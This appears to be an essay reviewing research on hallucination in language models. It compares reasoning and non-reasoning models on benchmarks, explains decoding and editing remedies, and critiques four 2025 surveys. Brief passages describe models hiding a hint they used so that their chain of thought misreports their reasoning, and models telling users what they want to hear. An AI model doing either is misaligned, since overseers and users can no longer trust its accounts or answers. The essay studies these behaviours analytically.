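Chain-of-Verification is the main self-checking method in Huang and colleagues' survey. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them, and then revises. If the draft states that a chemist was born in 1912 and studied in Leipzig, the questions would be when she was born and where she studied. The method uses no outside source, so it can only catch errors that the model doesn't repeat when it answers the questions. Huang and colleagues warn that it depends on an ability to self-correct that "may be unreliable", and that it takes extra time.

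Reasoning models often do something similar without a special prompt, rechecking a step in their chain of thought before they answer. If this worked as well as an external check, more reasoning should steadily reduce unsupported claims. HalluHard's legal questions, answered without search, partly test this prediction.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, unsupported claims | Claude Opus 4.5, unsupported claims |
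|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not reported |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

A little reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but further effort had no consistent effect. The dip and rise in its figures may be noise, since the claims come from only 100 conversations. Effort made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's reasoning mode gave no benefit, averaging 76.8 per cent across all four subjects, compared with 75.8 per cent for its ordinary mode.

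Thinking can also help a model to recognise when it doesn't know something. In another 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about works of art and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and make things up about the obscure ones, perhaps because a faint memory of a real item encourages a guess. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with thinking than without it, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with thinking.

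None of these results shows what happened inside a chain of thought. Yao and colleagues did find reasoning models repeating the same mistaken idea within a chain, though most wrong answers had some other cause. HalluHard shows that mistakes also recur between turns of a conversation, with 3 to 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first reply coming up again in later ones. On the tasks that require citations, hallucination rates also rose as conversations went on, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own mistakes.

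That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Follow-up questions may require finer details, which would raise the rate even if the model's earlier replies had no effect. The coding conversations suggest that the questions matter, because the rate fell as the requests became narrower.

A check is more likely to catch errors when the model can compare its answer with something other than its memory. This may be why thinking step by step helped V3 with summaries, where the article was in the prompt. The two-answer filter that Kalai and colleagues tested compared only the model's own answers, and it missed errors the model made twice. Huang and colleagues also describe methods that retrieve evidence after the first draft and revise the draft where the evidence contradicts it. When a model has learned a fact wrongly, this is a sounder design than asking it again.

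The survey's cautious account of self-checking still holds. Some models do part of this checking in their long chains of thought, but that doesn't replace an external check. It also doesn't test Chain-of-Verification, which might still help if a reasoning model answered the checking questions without seeing its draft.

### Decoding and editing

Some decoding remedies in the survey aim to reduce the factual errors that random sampling was found to cause. Factual-nucleus sampling, for example, draws each word from a shortlist of likely candidates that narrows as a sentence goes on and widens again at the start of the next. The rationale is that varying the words is safe at the start of a sentence but could produce a wrong date or name near the end.

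HalluHard gives some reason to doubt that this would help much now. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates were largely stable across temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is. If that holds, reducing randomness alone would do little on questions like theirs. They mention the finding only briefly, and it comes from one benchmark, so the claim that randomness is an important cause seems outdated for newer models but not clearly refuted.

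DoLa and inference-time intervention work differently, using information from inside the model. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and one can calculate each layer's probabilities for the next word. DoLa compares the final layer with an earlier one and favours words whose probability rose most between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". An early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Greedy decoding would pick "Sydney", but DoLa would pick "Canberra" because its probability rose eightfold, while that of "Sydney" rose by half.

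Inference-time intervention finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones, then pushes the activations in that direction as the model writes. Neither method gives the model new facts, so they can help only when the model has stored the right answer but would otherwise fail to state it.

A third method, context-aware decoding, aims to improve faithfulness. It calculates the probability of each next word with and without the supplied document, then favours words that the document makes more likely. This should discourage additions like R1's "South Korean", which come from the model's memory rather than the article.

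All three methods date from before o1-preview, and Huang and colleagues describe them for non-reasoning models. Neither HalluHard nor Vectara's comparisons apply them, so the newer results don't contradict the survey's account of these methods. It isn't clear that the methods would work on reasoning models. A developer would have to decide whether to apply them to the chain of thought, the final answer or both. A useful chain of thought may include a false hypothesis that the model goes on to reject, and a method that steers every sentence towards truth could interfere with that.

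Model editing changes a small part of a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, for instance after a country elects a new president. It suits a known error with a known correction, but is poorly suited to a model that invents details about thousands of obscure people, because someone would first have to find each mistake and the right answer. Reasoning adds another difficulty, because a long chain of reasoning may draw on related facts the edit didn't change, such as the previous president's party or policies. HalluHard and Vectara's tests don't measure whether this happens often enough to matter, so that would take other experiments on reasoning models.

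Outsiders can rarely use any of these methods on closed models such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, because customers send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. DoLa needs calculations from intermediate layers, inference-time intervention alters activations, and editing alters parameters, all of which the developer keeps private. Context-aware decoding needs less access, but it still requires the probabilities of all plausible next words and control over which one comes next. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold this access, since it would help competitors copy a model. They could use the methods themselves without announcing it. For most customers, retrieval and a separate checking step are the practical choices, because both work with text alone.

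## What surveys written since 2025 changed

A survey written after the first reports on o3 could correct older ones by reporting that some reasoning models hallucinate more than their predecessors and by adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to the causes. Four surveys published between July and September 2025 show how much of this had reached the review literature.

Three of the surveys written since 2025 cover hallucination in general. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, posted in July, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to derive hallucination from theorems of mathematical logic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), which appeared in August, sorts hallucinations by type and cause and recommends websites for comparing models. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025), published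 on 30 September, combines a literature review with a method for deciding whether the prompt or the model caused a hallucination.

The fourth survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), covers how reasoning affects a model's truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Only a few pages are about hallucination, but they contain most of the new findings.

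### Four questions

The table compares the surveys on the same four questions. The entries for Anh-Hoang and colleagues refer to their literature review and account of causes.

| Survey | Do reasoning models hallucinate more? | Are verifiable rewards a cause? | Does it use the incentive argument? | Is scoring that credits abstention a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not reported; they mention o1 as promising for detection | No; training after pretraining means fine-tuning and human feedback | No; posted before the argument | No; they want models trained to abstain |
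| Cossio | Not reported; he takes high mathematics scores as a good sign | No; one line on "over-optimization" for some metrics | No; posted before the argument | No; a deployed system may refuse as a fallback |
| Anh-Hoang and colleagues | Not reported; chain-of-thought prompting is a remedy | No; human feedback is a remedy | No; published 26 days after the preprint | No; remedies change the prompt, the model or the output |
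| Wang and colleagues | Yes, on "simpler, non-reasoning tasks" | Yes, as "outcome-based RL fine-tuning" | No; covers papers up to 30 June 2025 | No; they describe training rewards for "I don't know" |

The answers to the third question can't show whether survey authors accept the incentive argument, because all four surveys had little or no chance to consider it. Kalai and colleagues released their preprint on 4 September 2025, after two of the surveys had appeared and after the cut-off date of a third. The fourth, by Anh-Hoang and colleagues, appeared 26 days after the preprint. Journals usually take longer than that to review and publish an article, so it was probably finished too early to discuss the argument.

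The first two questions are fairer, though not equally fair to every survey. OpenAI published o3's hallucination rates in April 2025, and the main studies of abstention in reasoning models had appeared by the end of June. Cossio was still collecting graphs for his survey on 9 July. Li and colleagues cite a web page they consulted on 3 March, so they may have written much of their text before OpenAI published the o3 rates.

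Timing is a weaker excuse on the fourth question, because Schulman had proposed penalties for wrong answers in 2023 and Zhang and colleagues reproduced his table in *Siren's Song*. Li and colleagues knew that survey, since they compared its coverage with their own.

### A survey of reasoning models

Wang and colleagues treat reasoning as both a tool against hallucination and a source of it. A chain of thought can help check a finished answer, and one method they describe splits the answer into separate claims and reasons about each in turn. They also discuss how building long reasoning into the model itself can cause hallucination. Huang and colleagues had little reason to make this distinction, because the models they reviewed mostly reasoned only when prompted to.

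These surveys also point out that reasoning models tend to write well-structured, persuasive answers, so users may be less likely to notice a false one. Two models with the same hallucination rate could therefore mislead people to different degrees.

These surveys mainly conclude that reasoning models do better than ordinary models on complex tasks but can hallucinate more on simple ones that need no reasoning. That division is too simple, because Kirichenko and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, also found less abstention in mathematics, where reasoning training is supposed to help.

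Wang and colleagues also contradict themselves about one of their main sources, Yao and colleagues. They first write that Yao and colleagues, like another group, consistently found higher rates of hallucination in reasoning models. In the next paragraph, they correctly write that Yao and colleagues found better performance on factual questions when developers combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. A reader who saw only the first passage would think Yao and colleagues had found the opposite about models trained that way, such as DeepSeek-R1.

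The survey's list of causes includes reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. This is much the same as training with verifiable rewards, which its background section defines as rewards from a simple deterministic function, usually binary and based on the outcome. The survey cites a study that names three problems with this training: the estimates of how to change the model's parameters are noisy, the model's predictions stay very uncertain, and training can settle on a poor solution because small changes don't improve it.

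All three problems concern how well the training algorithm finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Even a perfect algorithm would not favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer if both earned zero. Wang and colleagues therefore list the right stage of training but leave out this equal scoring, which best explains why models stop abstaining.

They come close to it when they discuss remedies. They report that Song and colleagues changed the reward to encourage "I don't know" on unanswerable questions, but the reward had no such effect until the researchers also added unanswerable problems to the training set. A developer who copied only the reward function would probably see refusals fall.

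Another remedy in the survey, FSPO, adds a second reward to the usual one for a correct final answer. The second reward depends on whether each step in the chain is factual, which the method judges using outside evidence. FSPO therefore penalizes false statements in the middle of a chain, which a check of the final answer alone can miss. But as Wang and colleagues describe it, neither reward gives credit for declining to answer.

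Surveys written since 2025 name longer chains of thought as a further cause of hallucination, because hallucinations occur more often in them. Hard questions tend to produce both longer chains and more errors, so that comparison can't show that length causes the errors. Later tests that gave the same model different thinking budgets found mixed effects, and on some tasks hardly any. The evidence from Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests with images is stronger.

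Wang and colleagues also use "faithfulness" in a second sense, which they warn researchers confuse with the first. A summary is faithful if it sticks to its source, whereas reasoning is faithful in their second sense if the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer. One test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's suggested answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint without mentioning the hint in its chain of thought, the chain is unfaithful.

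In the studies they review, models trained with verifiable rewards, including DeepSeek-R1, do better on that measure than ordinary models, though they still leave some hints unmentioned. So the training they list as a cause of hallucination may also make a model's account of its reasoning more honest. None of the older surveys' categories capture that trade-off, because they classify the answer by comparing it with facts, the source or the rest of the text.

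Wang and colleagues discuss abstention on unanswerable questions under both hallucination and robustness. They report only in the robustness section that false premises can lead a reasoning model to generate one line of reasoning after another without challenging the question.

### Abstention without a score

The three general surveys all give a formal definition of hallucination, and none of the definitions sets abstention apart.

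Li and colleagues assume that every question has a set of acceptable responses and call anything outside the set a hallucination. Cossio adopts the definition from *Hallucination is Inevitable*, in which each input has exactly one correct output. Anh-Hoang and colleagues say a hallucination occurs when a model assigns a higher probability to an ungrounded response than to a grounded one. Under the first two definitions, "I don't know" is either a correct answer or a hallucination, just as it is either right or wrong on a benchmark scored by accuracy. The third definition compares two answers and doesn't cover declining to answer.

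This creates a problem when the surveys recommend remedies. Cossio recommends that a system refuse to answer when its uncertainty is high, and suggests wording such as "I'm not confident enough to provide a reliable response". If the question has an answer, that refusal counts as a hallucination under his own definition.

Li and colleagues give abstention more space. They place it under a "Shifting Demand Strategy", which lets a model decline questions it would probably get wrong. They recognise that fine-tuning a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer, and they recommend better calibration to avoid both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

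Their explanation of poor calibration is more useful than the bare claim that fine-tuning forces models to answer. They write that pretraining often leaves a model reasonably well calibrated, but that fine-tuning and human feedback then make it overconfident by encouraging detailed, definite answers. They suggest that the same training reduces faithfulness hallucinations, because the model follows instructions better, but increases factual ones. If so, a combined hallucination rate could stay the same while the rates of both types changed.

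The surveys describe expected calibration error as a measure of overconfidence. The examiner groups answers by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent confidence, and gets 60 per cent of each group right. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the error is 15 points. This result reflects the model's overconfidence, but the measure gives no credit for declining questions the model is unsure about.

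Li and colleagues do criticise accuracy as a measure. On a test with 90 positive items and 10 negative ones, they point out, a model that knows nothing can score 90 per cent by always answering "positive". They recommend also reporting the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of positive items it finds. In their formulas every item still receives one of two labels, so the model can't leave any blank. They don't recognise that accuracy also rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

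They also propose retraining models to recover features from pretraining, in the hope of restoring calibration. But Kalai and Vempala, whom they cite in their introduction, proved that a model calibrated in a particular statistical sense has to make up some rare facts if it never abstains. The two kinds of calibration differ, so the proof doesn't refute the proposal, but it suggests that recovering the pretrained model's behaviour would do little to stop the model making up rare facts unless it also learned to abstain when uncertain.

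### Accuracy as a stand-in for truthfulness

Huang and colleagues described benchmarks as suitable testbeds for hallucination. Cossio goes further and recommends general tests of ability as indirect evidence about it. He writes that better scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, can be a proxy for greater robustness against hallucination. He names o4-mini, o3-mini and o1 among the models with the highest scores.

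OpenAI had already published PersonQA hallucination rates for all three models, and o4-mini's was about three times as high as either of the others. The models he groups together as strong at mathematics therefore differed greatly in how often they gave false answers about people. The o4-mini rate had been public for more than ten weeks when he retrieved the FrontierMath graph on 29 June, so his claim was wrong when he wrote it, at least for questions about people.

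He similarly infers that models trained with more computation are "inherently less prone to hallucinate". In the data he cites, each tenfold increase in training computation goes with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and about 17 on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. More knowledge should prevent some errors, but o3 hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA even though it was also more accurate.

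Kalai and colleagues later listed GPQA and the hardest MATH problems among the popular benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". Three of the four tests that Cossio names as parts of the Artificial Analysis intelligence index are also on that list. He could not have known their argument, but it applies to his advice. A developer who followed these scores to reduce hallucination might choose the model that guesses more.

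His fourth recommended website, LM Arena, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. He argues that voting directly penalises models that hallucinate, because people prefer factual responses. But earlier in the survey he describes evidence that users trust fluent text, often miss hallucinations unless told to check, and sometimes find a model's wrong answers more convincing than an expert's right ones. If that evidence is sound, votes are a poor way to detect the most persuasive errors.

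Cossio includes a direct test, Vectara's leaderboard for summaries, but incorrectly says that it uses human-labelled references. Vectara's detection model grades the summaries, as the caption of his graph indicates. The mistake matters because the detector misses many errors on harder material.

His survey also hints at a better approach. He warns that over-optimising a model for certain performance metrics can increase hallucination elsewhere, and he wants future evaluations to include uncertainty and calibration. Neither point amounts to a proposal to penalise wrong answers.

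### Data, training and inference under other names

None of the general surveys copies the three headings that Huang and colleagues used. Most of the contents survive all the same.

| Cause in the older scheme | Li and colleagues | Cossio | Anh-Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Outdated and contaminated data | Data-related factors | Under the model: biased, outdated or false text |
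| Training | Calibration lost after pretraining | Under the model: training processes | Under the model: limits of instruction tuning |
| Inference | Decoding that chooses one word at a time | Under the model: decoding and weak reasoning | Under the model: sampling |
| Added heading | Limits from mathematical logic | Prompts | Prompts |

Cossio's entries on training closely match the earlier work of Huang and colleagues. He defines "capability misalignment" as training a model to do more than its data support, and his "belief misalignment" includes telling users what they want to hear. Huang and colleagues had already traced hallucination to fine-tuning on new facts and to sycophancy.

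The long discussion under the mathematical heading adds little. Li and colleagues infer from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that language models must produce unverifiable statements. Under that theorem, any consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. But a language model isn't a system for deriving theorems, and it could answer "I don't know" even to a question that no program can settle. The argument also can't explain why o3 gave more false answers than o1, since the theorem would apply equally to both.

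Adding prompts as a cause of hallucination is a more practical change, because users can rewrite a vague question. To separate the effects of prompt and model, Anh-Hoang and colleagues calculate how much a model's hallucination rate varies between prompts and how much a prompt's rate varies between models. If a model's rates under three prompts are 10, 20 and 30 per cent, they differ from their mean by an average of 6.7 percentage points, so the model's prompt sensitivity is 0.067. This counts as low because it is below the boundary of 0.079, the median of their results. The boundary for variation between models is 0.057.

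The method can only detect causes whose effects differ between models or prompts. If every model hallucinated on 40 per cent of questions under every prompt, both measures would be zero and the hallucinations would be "unclassified", however serious the underlying fault. The method would therefore miss a pressure that affects the whole industry in the same way, such as the one the incentive argument describes. Because it uses medians, it also counts about half the results as high, even if all the differences are small.

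The old scheme may have made the new findings easier to overlook. Li and colleagues describe fine-tuning followed by human feedback as the standard method of training after pretraining. They cite the DeepSeek-R1 paper, which helped make verifiable rewards popular, but only as an example of what language models can do. Wang and colleagues had to explain how developers train reasoning models before discussing the models' faults, so their survey already had a place for the evidence when it appeared.

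Haste is another possible explanation. The reference list in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* credits one entry for *Hallucination is Inevitable* to the placeholder names "A. Author and B. Coauthor". The published text by Anh-Hoang and colleagues includes what looks like editing advice, a promise that a reviewer will see "how your paper goes beyond descriptive surveys". Authors who missed these lines may also have had little time to reconsider categories they took from earlier work.

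Four surveys are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and only one of the four is about reasoning models. That survey may have included the new findings because they were its subject. The general surveys do show that a survey can keep an old list of causes under new headings, even when those headings are meant to correct the list. A fair test of how general surveys treat the incentive argument would require surveys begun after September 2025.
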